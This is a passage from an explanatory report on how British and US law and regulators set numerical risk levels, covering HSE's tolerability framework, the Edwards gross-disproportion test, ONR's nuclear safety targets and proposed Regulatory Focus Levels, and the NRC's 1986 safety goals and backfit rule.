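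British law does contain some binding numbers. At the time of the 2001 document, the regulations on hazardous substances set maximum exposure limits for some chemicals. Employers could not exceed these limits and had to reduce exposure as far below them as was reasonably practicable. HSE placed the limits at the boundary between tolerable and unacceptable risk, so for these chemicals the law fixed a boundary that HSE otherwise sets in guidance.

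### Why a risk below one in a million can still be unlawful

HSE uses the one-in-a-million level to decide where to spend its effort. Below it, HSE does not usually press for further reductions unless reasonably practicable measures are available. The employer's duty has no such cut-off. The courts have held that "risk" in one of the Act's main duties means the possibility of danger, and HSE notes in its document that employers must reduce even low risks where this is reasonably practicable.

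A low risk can excuse an employer from expensive safety measures, but not from cheap ones. HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million in 2001. Suppose 200 workers each face a one-in-a-million risk of death per year from a machine, and a safety device would remove that risk for 20 years. On average, the device would prevent 0.004 deaths (200 × 0.000001 × 20), which is worth £4,000, leaving aside injuries and the discounting of future benefits. The employer should fit the device if it costs £500, but can almost certainly refuse if it costs £500,000.

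In most cases, employers don't need to do this calculation. HSE expects them to follow established good practice, whatever the estimated risk. An employer who leaves off a machine guard that the rest of the industry fits will find it hard to defend that choice with a calculation.

The average risk can also be low while some people face a much higher one. In the late 1990s, the average yearly risk of death from gas in Britain was about one in 1.5 million, below the broadly acceptable level. But some landlords were avoiding the cost of simple safety checks, which put their tenants, often young people, at greater risk. HSE took enforcement action despite the low average.

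### Edwards: the duty before there were numbers

The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes largely from a mining case decided almost 40 years before HSE published its first tolerability paper. A miner was killed when the side of an underground roadway collapsed, and his widow sued the National Coal Board. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the owner to secure the roof and sides of every such roadway, according to CASCAIDr (2017), a legal advice charity. The owner could escape liability only by proving that this was not reasonably practicable. The Board argued that it could not afford to shore up every roadway in its mines. The Court of Appeal ruled for the widow because the question was what it would have taken to secure the roadway that collapsed.

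In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), Lord Justice Asquith described the test as one in which the owner weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner may omit a precaution only if there is "a gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with what averting it would take.

The word "gross" means that an employer may have to buy a safety measure even if it costs more than its benefits are worth. Suppose the 200 workers from the earlier example face a risk of one in 10,000 per year, and a new guard would halve it for 20 years. The guard would prevent 0.2 deaths on average, worth £200,000. If it costs £300,000, an employer who only had to balance costs against benefits could refuse it. Under Edwards the employer would probably have to buy it, because few judges would call a cost of one and a half times the benefit grossly disproportionate.

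Neither Edwards nor HSE's 2001 document specifies how large the disproportion must be. HSE writes that there should be "a transparent bias on the side of health and safety" and leaves its size to the circumstances. The nuclear industry has developed a rule of thumb, according to the *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) by the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, an independent panel the government set up. At the upper level of risk, an operator can refuse a measure only if it costs at least ten times its benefit. At the lower level, the factor falls to one. With a factor of ten, the employer in the example would have to pay up to £2 million for the guard.

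The Coal Board had no published risk level to rely on, and one would not have helped much. A guidance number can help in assessing the risk, but it does not measure the cost of the missing precaution. Edwards also put the burden of proof on the owner, so a claimant can win without a number, and an employer who never compared the risk with the cost has little evidence to show the court.

### Commission v United Kingdom: an attack on the duty itself

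The most serious legal threat to this system concerned the wording of the binding duty, not the guidance numbers. A 1989 European directive made employers responsible for their workers' safety and health in every aspect of their work. In March 2005, when Britain was still in the European Union, the European Commission asked the European Court of Justice to declare that Britain had failed to implement the directive, because the 1974 Act required employers to ensure safety only so far as was reasonably practicable (European Court of Justice, 2007).

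Britain won in June 2007, and the Commission could not appeal. According to the summary in *Commission v United Kingdom (Social Policy)*, the court held that the directive stated a general duty of safety without specifying any form of liability, and that it did not make employers liable for accidents that were not their fault. The court also found that the Commission had not shown the British qualification to be incompatible with the directive.

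Lawyers read this as less than a full endorsement. McDonald (2007), in *Being reasonable*, attributed the result to the Commission's failure to make a clear argument based on evidence, and warned that the dispute might continue. Stewart (2007), in *The Oracle has spoken*, complained of the judgment's "Delphic obscurity", but pointed out that the lawfulness of all British health and safety law could depend on the directive.

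The case shows how much HSE's levels depend on the duty they interpret. The tolerable range assumes that an employer may leave some risk in place after taking every reasonable precaution. If the Commission had won, that employer might have been in breach whenever a worker was hurt, even if the risk had been one in a million. Meeting a guidance number could not have been a defence, because the dispute was about whether reasonable precautions were enough.

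### Baker v Quantum Clothing: a published number as a shield

A published number did protect employers in *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011). Knitting factory workers in the English Midlands had lost some of their hearing after years of noise, mostly between 85 and 90 decibels. A 1972 government code of practice gave 90 decibels, averaged over a working day, as the level employers should not exceed. The workers argued that their employers should have known that lower levels also damaged hearing. They relied partly on the Factories Act 1961, which required workplaces to be safe so far as was reasonably practicable.

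The Supreme Court ruled for the employers by three votes to two. The majority held that whether a workplace was safe depended on the knowledge and standards of the time. The code was official and clear, so an ordinary prudent employer could rely on it until the late 1980s, when stricter European rules were on the way.

The code's protection for employers was therefore temporary. It depended on what a reasonable employer could have known while the guidance was current, and it weakened once better information was available. The code would probably have counted against an employer who let the noise rise well above 90 decibels and then claimed not to know the danger.

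HSE's tolerability levels would probably give an employer a weaker defence than the noise code. The code told employers what to do about a hazard they could measure with a meter, whereas the levels describe how HSE makes its own decisions and depend on a calculation. The document that sets them out also states that the duty continues below one in a million, so an employer who relied on that figure alone could hardly claim that the guidance was misleading.

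The case also cast doubt on Edwards. In his judgment for the majority, Lord Mance called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the statute, which only requires employers to do what is reasonably practicable (quoted in Nail, 2025, *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*). The taskforce reports that lawyers disagree about whether his words bind other courts.

### The proposal to replace gross disproportion

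In November 2025 the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce recommended using secondary legislation under the 1974 Act to replace gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate to the risk (Recommendation 8). The government had asked the panel, led by the economist John Fingleton, how Britain could build nuclear projects faster and more cheaply.

Four of the new test's six factors would be familiar from Edwards: the nature of the hazard, its likelihood, the scale of the possible harm, and the cost, time and difficulty of the measure. A court would also consider whether a precaution might prevent "a desirable activity", which would bring the wider benefits of a power station into a test that does not explicitly count them now. Finally, it would consider relevant policy guidance from ministers or the regulator. If that guidance included HSE's levels, they would become part of the legal test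 for the first time, and a minister could influence the test by issuing new guidance.

The taskforce makes a reasonable case that the law is unclear. Some older judgments use a test of whether the precautions are disproportionate to the risk, others require gross disproportion, and Lord Mance rejected the stricter wording. The taskforce adds that other countries do not use the concept of gross disproportion, and that the international radiation protection body refers to "proportionate" decisions. Nail's law firm, Burges Salmon, had proposed a test that he describes as substantively identical to the report's. He expects the recommendation to matter well beyond the nuclear industry, as it would if it changed the general meaning of the 1974 Act.

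It is less clear that the legal test causes the excessive caution the taskforce complains of. The taskforce found that operators mostly argue in qualitative terms and seldom use cost-benefit analysis, so few of them can be working out whether a cost is grossly disproportionate. It also praises the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which saved about £94 million under the existing law by pushing for a proportionate approach to earthquake protection at a new building. A note from the Hazards Forum's *Risk regulation and innovation what needs to change* offers another explanation. It reports that people increasingly take ALARP to mean as low as the regulator will permit, so that doing more than the law requires may be a rational choice for operators. A new definition would not remove that incentive unless operators became more willing to argue with the regulator.

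The taskforce also does not answer a practical argument for gross disproportion. Risk estimates can be badly wrong, as the expert teams' conflicting figures for the same ammonia pipe showed. Making employers spend somewhat more than the calculated benefit gives workers some protection if the calculation understates the risk. Under a simple proportionality test, the employer in the £300,000 guard example would have a much better case for refusing.

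The wider reforms have critics, including campaign groups in the ONR-NGO Forum (2025), which complained that the taskforce's interim report claimed to have evidence but presented none. The final report did contain case studies, but Sussex University researchers Stirling and Johnstone still argue in *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026) that the reforms rest on assumption and play down safety risks. The barristers' chambers 39 Essex, in *A "Radical Reset" or Regulatory Recalibration?* (2026), accept that clearer law could help but warn that treating caution as inefficiency could change the standard for judging what is proportionate. They also expect grounds for legal challenge if regulators appear to put speed before their safety duties.

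The government's reply, *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026), was narrower than the proposal. Ministers promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for employers in the nuclear industry, but not to abolish the term, and they said that any change must maintain the protection of workers and the public. The document also states the test backwards, as a benefit grossly disproportionate to the cost. Since Edwards, the question has been whether the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

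Ministers planned to consult by summer 2026 and finalise the change by the end of the year. In May they announced a Nuclear Regulation Bill in *The King's Speech 2026*, and 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* lists proportionality among the reforms it might include. In June the energy department was still preparing the bill, according to a minister's written answer to Parliament (Shanks, 2026, *Nuclear Power*). By September the work was behind schedule. Wangmo (2026) reports in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that the Centre for British Progress found significant headway on only 10 of the taskforce's 47 recommendations, and that some clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late. In November the government still aimed to complete the whole package by the end of 2027 (Bradstock, 2026, *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by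 2027*). Until new legislation takes effect, employers have to work with Edwards and with Lord Mance's doubt about it.

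## British nuclear regulation: guidance targets that came to be treated as requirements

At British nuclear sites, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) enforces the same duty to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable, but it uses many more numbers than HSE does elsewhere. A nuclear operator needs a licence and must write a safety case, which sets out the evidence that its plant is safe. ONR's inspectors assess the safety case using a handbook, the Safety Assessment Principles, which contains nine numerical targets. Two of the figures are legal dose limits and the rest are guidance. In 2025 an official review found that operators and inspectors were treating the guidance as requirements, and ONR has since proposed to rename part of the guidance and raise several of the numbers.

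### Nine targets with two levels each

Four of the targets concern radiation doses and five concern the risk or frequency of accidents. The doses are in millisieverts (mSv), thousandths of a sievert, a unit that weights radiation by its likely harm to the body. Each target has an upper figure, the Basic Safety Level, and a lower one, the Basic Safety Objective. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014) gives these values:

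| Target | Basic Safety Level | Basic Safety Objective |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Yearly dose to one employee | Radiation workers: 20 mSv (legal limit); others: 2 mSv | Radiation workers: 1 mSv; others: 0.1 mSv |
| 2. Average yearly dose to a group of radiation workers | 10 mSv | 0.5 mSv |
| 3. Yearly dose to anyone off the site | 1 mSv (legal limit) | 0.02 mSv |
| 4. Dose from a fault that the design must cope with | On site: 20 to 500 mSv; off site: 1 to 100 mSv; higher for rarer faults | On site: 0.1 mSv; off site: 0.01 mSv |
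| 5. Yearly risk of death from accidents, person on site | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 6. Yearly frequency of any single accident, by dose on site | 1 in 10 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| 7. Yearly risk of death from accidents, person off site | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 8. Yearly frequency of all accidents at a facility, by dose off site | 1 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1 million |
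| 9. Yearly frequency of accidents that kill 100 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

The Basic Safety Level works like a presumptive limit. ONR expects every new facility to meet it. An older plant that doesn't meet it may keep running only if the operator can show that no further improvement is reasonably practicable in the short term and has a plan to reduce the risk as soon as it can. Otherwise, ONR will consider shutting the plant down. The two legal limits allow no such latitude because they are set by the Ionising Radiations Regulations 2017.

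Inspectors use the Basic Safety Objective to decide when to stop asking for further risk reduction. Once risk is below it, ONR considers pressing the operator further a poor use of its staff and of public money. The operator's duty continues below the objective, as it does below HSE's broadly acceptable level, but an operator may stop before reaching the objective if further reduction is not reasonably practicable. ONR therefore warns that operators should not, in general, use the objectives as design targets or as proof that a risk is ALARP.

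Both levels derive largely from HSE's tolerability figures. A radiation worker at the 20 mSv limit has a yearly risk of death of about 8 in 10,000, and HSE's ceiling for workers is 1 in 1,000. ONR therefore allowed accidents to add 1 in 10,000, which keeps the total just under the ceiling. The objective for large accidents has the same frequency as the old Dutch guide value for 100 deaths. It is harder to meet because ONR counts cancer deaths up to a century after the accident, while the Dutch calculation excludes them.

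### Where 0.02 millisieverts comes from

The objective for people living near a nuclear site combines two numbers. HSE treats a yearly risk of death of one in a million as broadly acceptable. Radiation protection bodies estimate that a dose of one sievert gives a member of the public a 5% chance of dying from the resulting cancer. Dividing the first by the second gives the dose:

0.000001 per year ÷ 0.05 per sievert = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 mSv, per year

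The division works only if risk is proportional to dose all the way down to zero, an assumption known as the linear no-threshold model. Its critics think it exaggerates the danger of small doses, and a US executive order has signalled a move away from it. The international commission that recommends it admits that health effects at low doses are uncertain, but still considers the model the best tool for setting protection policy.

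A dose of 0.02 mSv is tiny by everyday standards. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, which carried out the 2025 review, puts the average British dose from all sources at 2.7 mSv a year and the dose from one transatlantic flight at 0.08 mSv. On the linear model, 2.7 mSv a year carries an annual risk of about 1 in 7,400, which is above the level HSE calls unacceptable for the public. These comparisons help explain why engineers find 0.02 mSv hard to take seriously as a measure of danger, but they don't make the objective wrong. HSE's levels apply to risks that an employer creates and could reduce, whereas most of the 2.7 mSv comes from nature and medicine.

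The same division would give an objective for workers of 0.025 mSv a year, which corresponds to a risk of one in a million at the slightly lower risk factor for adults of working age. HSE thought this far below what people who work with radiation could reasonably achieve, so in 1992 it chose 2 mSv instead. The public figure had some practical support. According to ONR, evidence to the Hinkley Point inquiry suggested that 0.02 mSv was about as low as was reasonably practicable for a new plant on a fresh site. ONR thought a less demanding figure might be more realistic for older sites with many facilities.

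### Lower objectives in 2006

The "L" in BSL stood for "limit" in HSE's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Plants* (1992), and HSE would not consider licensing a proposed plant that did not meet the BSL. The 2006 edition changed "limit" to "level". According to *The new safety assessment principles*, by the safety consultancy Risktec, operators could then exceed a BSL that was not a legal limit if they had an extremely robust case that the risk was ALARP.

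The same edition tightened three of the lower figures. The objective fell from 2 to 1 mSv for radiation workers, from 0.5 to 0.1 mSv for other employees, and from 1 to 0.5 mSv for the group average. Average doses in the industry had fallen by more than a factor of three between 1992 and 2004, and the regulator lowered the objectives to match. ONR explains that estimates of the risk from radiation "did not change significantly".

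The argument for this is that low doses are evidently practicable if most of the industry achieves them, so an operator with higher doses should have to explain them. But the objective's stated purpose was to mark the level below which a risk no longer deserves an inspector's time, and a dose of 0.4 mSv does not become more dangerous because other plants have reduced theirs. An objective that follows industry performance also gives operators less reason to improve, since a good result may become the next expectation.

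The 0.02 mSv objective for the public had been at that level since 1992 and did not change in 2006. The taskforce writes loosely that the dose targets "have also been lowered over time", in a passage that uses the public figure as its main example of excessive caution, but the reductions applied to the targets for workers' doses. If the public objective became stricter in practice, that was because of how people used it.

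### How guidance hardened

The regulator had always told operators that the principles were for its own staff. Risktec reports that inspectors repeated this at an industry seminar in January 2007 and added that the new edition had no legal status. The inspectors also said they were already using it for all assessments, and admitted that nobody had run trials to see what effect the new numbers would have. Risktec advised operators to review their own safety principles against the regulator's, and to talk to inspectors before spending money on work the inspectors might reject. This was sensible advice for any single company, but if every operator follows it, the guidance will shape designs almost as a regulation would.

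In November 2025 the taskforce concluded that operators and inspectors treat the objectives as "true 'targets' and 'objectives'". Defenders of the objectives had told it that the numbers only guide inspectors on when to stop. It replied that the principles also describe the objectives as reflecting "modern standards and expectations". The taskforce thought the names themselves encouraged people to treat the numbers as requirements. It also blamed a shortage of expertise among operators, who follow published guidance because they lack the staff to argue for anything else.

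Its most detailed example concerns a rule of good practice, not one of the nine targets. When Hitachi-GE submitted a Japanese reactor design for British approval, some inspectors objected to the height at which it handled spent fuel. They cited a 30 cm lifting limit from Sizewell B, a reactor of a fundamentally different type. One suggested alternative was a ramp that needed a structure 230 metres long. The guidance was not binding, and ONR eventually accepted the original design, but by then the company had spent a lot of time and money on the dispute.

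It is difficult to check how far the dose objectives themselves came to be treated as requirements. The taskforce consulted widely but did not cite individual responses, because it wanted people to speak openly. It describes the cost of the objectives as substantial but gives no figure. However, ONR has admitted parts of the taskforce's diagnosis. In *Response to the Nuclear Task Force Interim Report*, a letter to the taskforce, ONR director Grant (2025) acknowledged that operators seldom challenge ONR's decisions and that an independent study of its culture had found a tendency towards perfectionism and risk aversion. Grant also defended the value of independent assessment and cited the same study's praise for ONR's professionalism.

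One of the taskforce's comparisons is unfair. It says that the British objectives are stricter than international practice because Canadian and Japanese operators plan for public doses of no more than 0.1 to 0.3 mSv a year. Those figures are dose constraints, which are upper bounds for planning, and Britain has one too, of 0.3 mSv for a single new source. The objective of 0.02 mSv is the point at which an inspector stops pressing for lower doses, so it should be lower than a constraint. The comparison holds only if operators design to the objective, which is what the taskforce was trying to show.

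### A presumption instead of a safe harbour

The taskforce recommended that ministers direct ONR and the Environment Agency to treat risks at or below the broadly acceptable level as ALARP "unless there are strong and compelling reasons to the contrary". It also considered a safe harbour, a fixed dose below which the law would treat a risk as ALARP. Operators would then have known exactly when they had done enough. The taskforce decided against it because it thought ministers could achieve proportionate regulation with this presumption.

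The difference between a safe harbour and a presumption would matter where a precaution costs almost nothing. Suppose a site gives its nearest neighbour 0.015 mSv a year, and moving a waste container to the other side of a building would halve the dose. Under a safe harbour, the operator could refuse. Under the presumption, ONR could still ask for the move, but it would have to argue that an improvement at almost no cost is a compelling reason. A direction to regulators would also probably leave the employer's duty under the 1974 Act unchanged, so a court could still find that the operator should have moved the container.

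Ministers accepted all the taskforce's recommendations in principle but have not issued this direction. The UK government asked an expert panel to consider whether one would be appropriate.

### Regulatory Focus Levels

ONR had started to revise the principles before the taskforce's final report. In September 2025, a month after the taskforce published its interim findings, ONR (2025) announced a review and planned to publish the result in summer 2026. It did not release a draft for consultation until July 2026. In the draft, ONR (2026) proposes renaming the targets "risk indicators" and the objectives "Regulatory Focus Levels". It states that these levels are not targets for operators, who may choose their own measures of risk.

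The new name comes with higher numbers for some doses:

| Dose | Objective in 1992 | Objective in 2014 | Proposed Regulatory Focus Level | Change from 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation workers, yearly | 2 mSv | 1 mSv | 1 mSv | None |
| Group average, yearly | 1 mSv | 0.5 mSv | 0.5 mSv | None |
| Other employees, yearly | 0.5 mSv | 0.1 mSv | 0.5 mSv | 5 times higher |
| Anyone off the site, yearly | 0.02 mSv | 0.02 mSv | 0.1 mSv | 5 times higher |
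| Design fault, person on site | No equivalent figure | 0.1 mSv | 0.5 mSv | 5 times higher |
| Design fault, person off site | No equivalent figure | 0.01 mSv | 0.1 mSv | 10 times higher |

The proposal reverses the 2006 cut for other employees but keeps the cuts for radiation workers. It also keeps the figures for accident risk, except that it merges the two targets on individual risk.

ONR's reasons for the new public figure are mostly practical. It considered doses around existing sites and modern designs, and how accurately they can be measured. It did not repeat the old derivation, and the new figure is inconsistent with it. At 5% per sievert, 0.1 mSv a year is a risk of five in a million. For other employees, 0.5 mSv is about 20 in a million. Yet ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), the consultation draft, still describes a Regulatory Focus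 Level as the boundary of broadly acceptable risk and puts that boundary at one in a million. ONR could defend a higher level on practical grounds, as HSE did for radiation workers in 1992, but it would need to explain the mismatch.

A smaller change of wording may have as much effect. Under the 1992 wording, inspectors "need not" seek further improvements once a plant met the objective, whereas under the draft they "should not", provided that the risk estimate is credible. Inspectors could previously press for a cheap precaution even when the risk was already below the objective, and the draft discourages this. It gives operators something close to a safe harbour from ONR, although their legal duty still applies.

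### The missing panel report

The taskforce wanted the government to define tolerable nuclear risk first and regulators to revise their numbers afterwards. The government agreed to convene the panel and gave it until June 2026. It asked the panel to compare ONR's approach with those of foreign nuclear regulators and of British regulators in other hazardous sectors, and to judge whether HSE's framework properly weighs nuclear risks against benefits. It also asked whether ONR should derive numerical targets from that framework at all. The panel's remit excluded the linear no-threshold model, the legal dose limits and HSE's general tolerability levels.

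ONR was still waiting for the panel's findings when it opened its consultation on 27 July. It said it would update its risk framework once it had them, and left open a further revision after 2026. The delay to risk definitions that Wangmo reported in September is consistent with the panel missing its June deadline. The consultation closed on 18 September, and the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026) gave December as the expected date for the final text. As of early December 2026, neither the panel's findings nor the final principles appear to be public, so the proposed levels are still a draft and the 2014 objectives remain in use.

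### Needless cost or a lower standard?

The taskforce and the government see the higher numbers as a correction, because they believe that treating the targets as requirements made nuclear projects more expensive without any useful benefit to health. A rough calculation supports them for the smallest doses. Suppose 200 people near a plant each receive 0.1 mSv a year, and extra shielding would cut this to 0.02 mSv for 60 years. On the linear model, the shielding would prevent about 0.05 deaths, worth roughly £50,000 at the value HSE used in 2001. Even with a disproportion factor of ten, an operator could refuse to spend more than about £500,000, which would pay for little work at a nuclear power station.

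But operators could make the same calculation under the old objective, because the principles always allowed them to stop short of that objective when further reduction was not reasonably practicable. If they spent more, it was because they were reluctant to argue or inspectors were reluctant to listen. Raising the number lowers what that reluctance costs but does not remove it, and operators may start designing to 0.1 mSv.

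Critics can read the same events as a regulator relaxing a safety expectation without a vote in Parliament. Neither input to the 0.02 mSv figure has changed, and the government has said it will not revisit them, yet ONR can raise the figure fivefold after an eight-week consultation. The earlier evidence that new plants on fresh sites could practicably meet 0.02 mSv also counts against a uniform increase, because the reforms are mainly meant to get new plants built. ONR's own 2014 text would have supported an increase limited to older sites with many facilities.

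The regulator tightened the worker objectives in 2006 by the same route, also without new evidence about risk, so any objection to the procedure now applies equally to that change. The political setting has changed, however. The government plans to legislate so that ONR can consider economic growth, climate and national security, and ministers are regularly reviewing ONR's progress while it revises its numbers.

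39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* says that risks that would now stop a licence application may become acceptable. But the draft raises only the lower levels, so a plant that fails a Basic Safety Level today would still fail it.

The wider disagreement is about what nuclear power is worth. The taskforce argues that the government should count the benefit of burning less gas when it decides how much nuclear risk is tolerable. It estimates that one reactor at Hinkley Point C could prevent 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year. Stirling and Johnstone, in the brief republished by nuclear-news, object that the government never compared nuclear power with cheaper and faster alternatives. If another low-carbon source could replace the same gas, the climate benefit is a weak reason to tolerate more radiation. They also suspect a military motive,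 sustaining the industry that builds Britain's nuclear submarines. The taskforce denies that it intends to weaken safety and expects simpler rules to improve it by directing effort to the larger risks.

### The two legal dose limits

Throughout, the legal limits have stayed at 20 mSv a year for radiation workers and 1 mSv for the public. Both figures were already in the 1992 principles, which HSE wrote anticipating changes to the radiation regulations. The taskforce did not ask for higher limits and noted that the existing ones match international standards. The government excluded the limits from the panel's review, and ONR's draft repeats them unchanged.

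The legal limits had some protection from their form, since ministers would have to amend the regulations to raise them. But there was also little reason to raise them. The public limit is 50 times the old objective and the worker limit 20 times, so a modern plant that comes close to the objectives is in no danger of breaching the limits. The pressure fell on the objectives because designers were spending money to meet them.

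## The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors under a law that requires "adequate protection" of the public but does not define it numerically. In 1986 the NRC published two numerical objectives for the risk that a nuclear plant adds for people living nearby. These are policy goals, and a plant does not have to meet them to get a licence. They have mainly constrained the agency's own staff, who must normally show that a new safety requirement would bring a substantial benefit, which is hard when a plant already meets the goals. The agency's radiation dose limits, by contrast, are binding regulations. A 2026 proposal would keep the main limits but add new ways to exceed them.

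### From Three Mile Island to a policy statement

Early US reactor regulation relied on cautious engineering assumptions because nobody could calculate the probability of a severe accident. The first large study of reactor risk appeared in 1975. Four years later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and two official inquiries told the NRC to explain more clearly how safe it wanted reactors to be. The agency's expert advisory committee produced the first trial set of goals in 1980, according to the NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*.

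The committee's draft resembled the later British scheme, with an upper limit and a lower goal for each kind of risk. Some of its figures were based on an estimate that pollution from a coal plant would kill 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt hours. For the same amount of nuclear electricity, the committee therefore proposed a limit of 10 delayed cancer deaths and a goal of fewer than two. It also gave a little extra weight to accidents that kill many people quickly, by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so an accident with 1,000 early deaths would count as about 4,000. The Dutch group-risk formula squares the number of deaths, which gives large accidents much more weight.

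The Commission kept little of this and in 1983 adopted a simpler set of goals for a two-year trial, during which nobody could use them in licensing or litigate them in the agency's hearings. They included a core-melt frequency of less than one in 10,000 per year and a guideline for spending on safety. The final policy statement of August 1986 omitted both.

### How the two numbers are derived

The statement begins with two goals in words. Nuclear plants should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health. The risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of other viable ways of generating electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks. Two health objectives then give the goals a numerical form:

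- For an average person within one mile of the site boundary, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents.
- For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

In the 1980s about 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year, and about 2 in 1,000 died of cancer. The objectives are therefore:

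prompt death: 0.001 × 5 in 10,000 = 5 in 10 million per year

cancer: 0.001 × 2 in 1,000 = 2 in 1 million per year

The figure for prompt death is half the Dutch limit for homes near chemical plants, but it is an average over everyone within a mile, whereas the Dutch limit applies at each house. A plant could therefore meet the objective even if someone living at its fence faced a risk above that figure.

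The Commission chose 0.1% because it thought people living near a plant would then have no special reason for concern, though it added that a higher risk would not necessarily be significant. The objective is a percentage, so it loosens when other dangers grow. Accidental deaths in the United States have risen since 1986, largely because of drug overdoses, which are no reason to tolerate more risk from reactors. In practice, the industry still uses the original figure of 5 in 10 million.

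The advisory committee pointed out in 1985 that the cancer objective measures individual risk rather than societal risk, because it does not depend on how many people are affected. A plant with 500,000 neighbours can meet it at the same average risk as a plant with 5,000, though its accidents would cause a hundred times as many cancers. The 1983 version had averaged the risk over everyone within 50 miles. Cutting the distance to 10 miles made the objective stricter, because people further away receive lower doses, which lowers the average, but it also left those people out of the calculation.

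### Substitutes for the health objectives

Calculating whether a plant meets either health objective is laborious. An analyst must follow each accident from the first equipment failure to the release of radioactive material, and then account for weather, evacuation and the doses people receive. The NRC therefore uses surrogates, which measure how often an accident reaches an earlier stage.

| Surrogate | Value | What it measures |
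|---|---|---|
| Core damage frequency | 1 in 10,000 per year | Accidents that severely damage the reactor core |
| Conditional containment failure probability | 1 in 10 | The chance that the containment building fails once the core is damaged |
| Large early release frequency | 1 in 100,000 per year | Large releases that happen before people nearby can evacuate |
| Large release frequency | 1 in 1 million per year | Any large release, a guideline proposed in the 1986 statement |

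The product of the first two values is one in 100,000, the value for a large early release. That product matches the objective for prompt death if such a release would give the average person within a mile about a 5% chance of dying (0.00001 × 0.05 = 5 in 10 million).

The large-release guideline never worked because the Commission adopted it without defining "large". Staff spent years trying to define it. In 1993 they concluded that any definition, combined with a frequency of one in a million, would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, and the Commission let them stop work on it.

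In 1990 the commissioners told staff that the surrogates must not amount to "a de facto new Large Release Guideline" or become requirements themselves. When reactor designers proposed a core damage frequency of one in 100,000 for new plants, ten times lower than the NRC's benchmark, the Commission applauded the proposal but said it would not base new requirements on the industry's figure. By contrast, the British regulator lowered its objectives for workers' doses in 2006 because the industry had reduced those doses.

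The Commission also kept the policy statement short. NRC (1999), a staff paper on revising the statement, quotes the commissioners' warning that too many numbers would make it "overly prescriptive". In January 2001, staff proposed a new version that included the core damage and large early release figures. The Commission turned it down, and the 1986 text is still in force.

### Adequate protection and the cost of safety

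The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let the regulator decide what adequate protection means. The NRC presumes that a plant provides adequate protection if it complies with the agency's regulations, though the agency can order more if it discovers a new hazard. In 1990 the Commission described adequate protection as a finding about a particular plant on a particular site, whereas the safety goals were for judging the regulations in general. The Commission added that risk calculations were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards.

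The advisory committee accepted that the goals should not decide individual licences, but it wanted them to have more influence. It argued that the regulations are adequate only if the plants licensed under them, as a group, meet the goals. It thought the staff were treating the goals as an aspiration that plants might never reach.

A dispute about backfits, which are new requirements for plants that already have a licence or permit, gave the NRC another reason, this time a legal one, to keep the goals separate from adequate protection. In 1985 the NRC adopted a rule that made staff justify the cost of backfits, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, challenged it. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987), the D.C. Circuit struck down the rule because it left room for the agency to consider cost when deciding what adequate protection required. The court held that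 the NRC must secure adequate protection whatever it costs, and may consider cost only when it requires more than adequate protection.

The NRC rewrote the rule in 1988 to exempt backfits needed for adequate protection. The group sued again, arguing that the exemption meant little because the NRC had not defined "adequate protection." In 1989 the same court upheld the new rule and accepted that the NRC could decide case by case what protection was adequate.

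These rulings made the legal status of the goals important. If the Commission had defined adequate protection as meeting the two health objectives, every plant that missed them would have had to improve regardless of cost. Because the goals are policy, they apply only to safety improvements beyond adequate protection, where the Commission can consider cost.

### How the goals came to limit new requirements

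Under the backfit rule, the NRC can impose a requirement that goes beyond adequate protection only if it shows that the requirement would bring "a substantial increase" in overall safety and that the increase justifies the cost. The British gross disproportion test puts the burden of proof on the operator instead. A measure whose benefits roughly equal its costs could therefore be compulsory in Britain but impossible for the NRC to impose.

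The safety goals influence the first test. In *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, Travers (2001), the head of the NRC staff, wrote that the safety goal policy statement was not a regulation but had influenced the agency's guidelines for analysing backfits. Under the 1995 version of those guidelines, staff screen a proposal by estimating how much it would reduce the frequency of core damage. A reduction of one in 10,000 per year or more counts as clearly substantial. For smaller reductions, staff look more closely at the figures and at how well the containment would hold, and sometimes a manager has to decide.

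Suppose a plant's core damage frequency is 4 in 100,000 per year, which is within the benchmark of one in 10,000. Even a device that prevented every core-damage accident would reduce the frequency by only 4 in 100,000, which is less than the clearly substantial amount. The safer a plant is calculated to be, the harder it is for the NRC to require further improvements. In the 1983 trial version, the Commission explicitly told staff to do no further cost-benefit analysis once a plant met all the objectives. It dropped that instruction in 1986, but the screening criteria brought back some of its effect.

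The limit is not absolute, because the Commission has never fixed a threshold for "substantial" and said in 1993 that staff could also make qualitative arguments. Staff tried to make such arguments after Fukushima.

### The filtered-vent dispute

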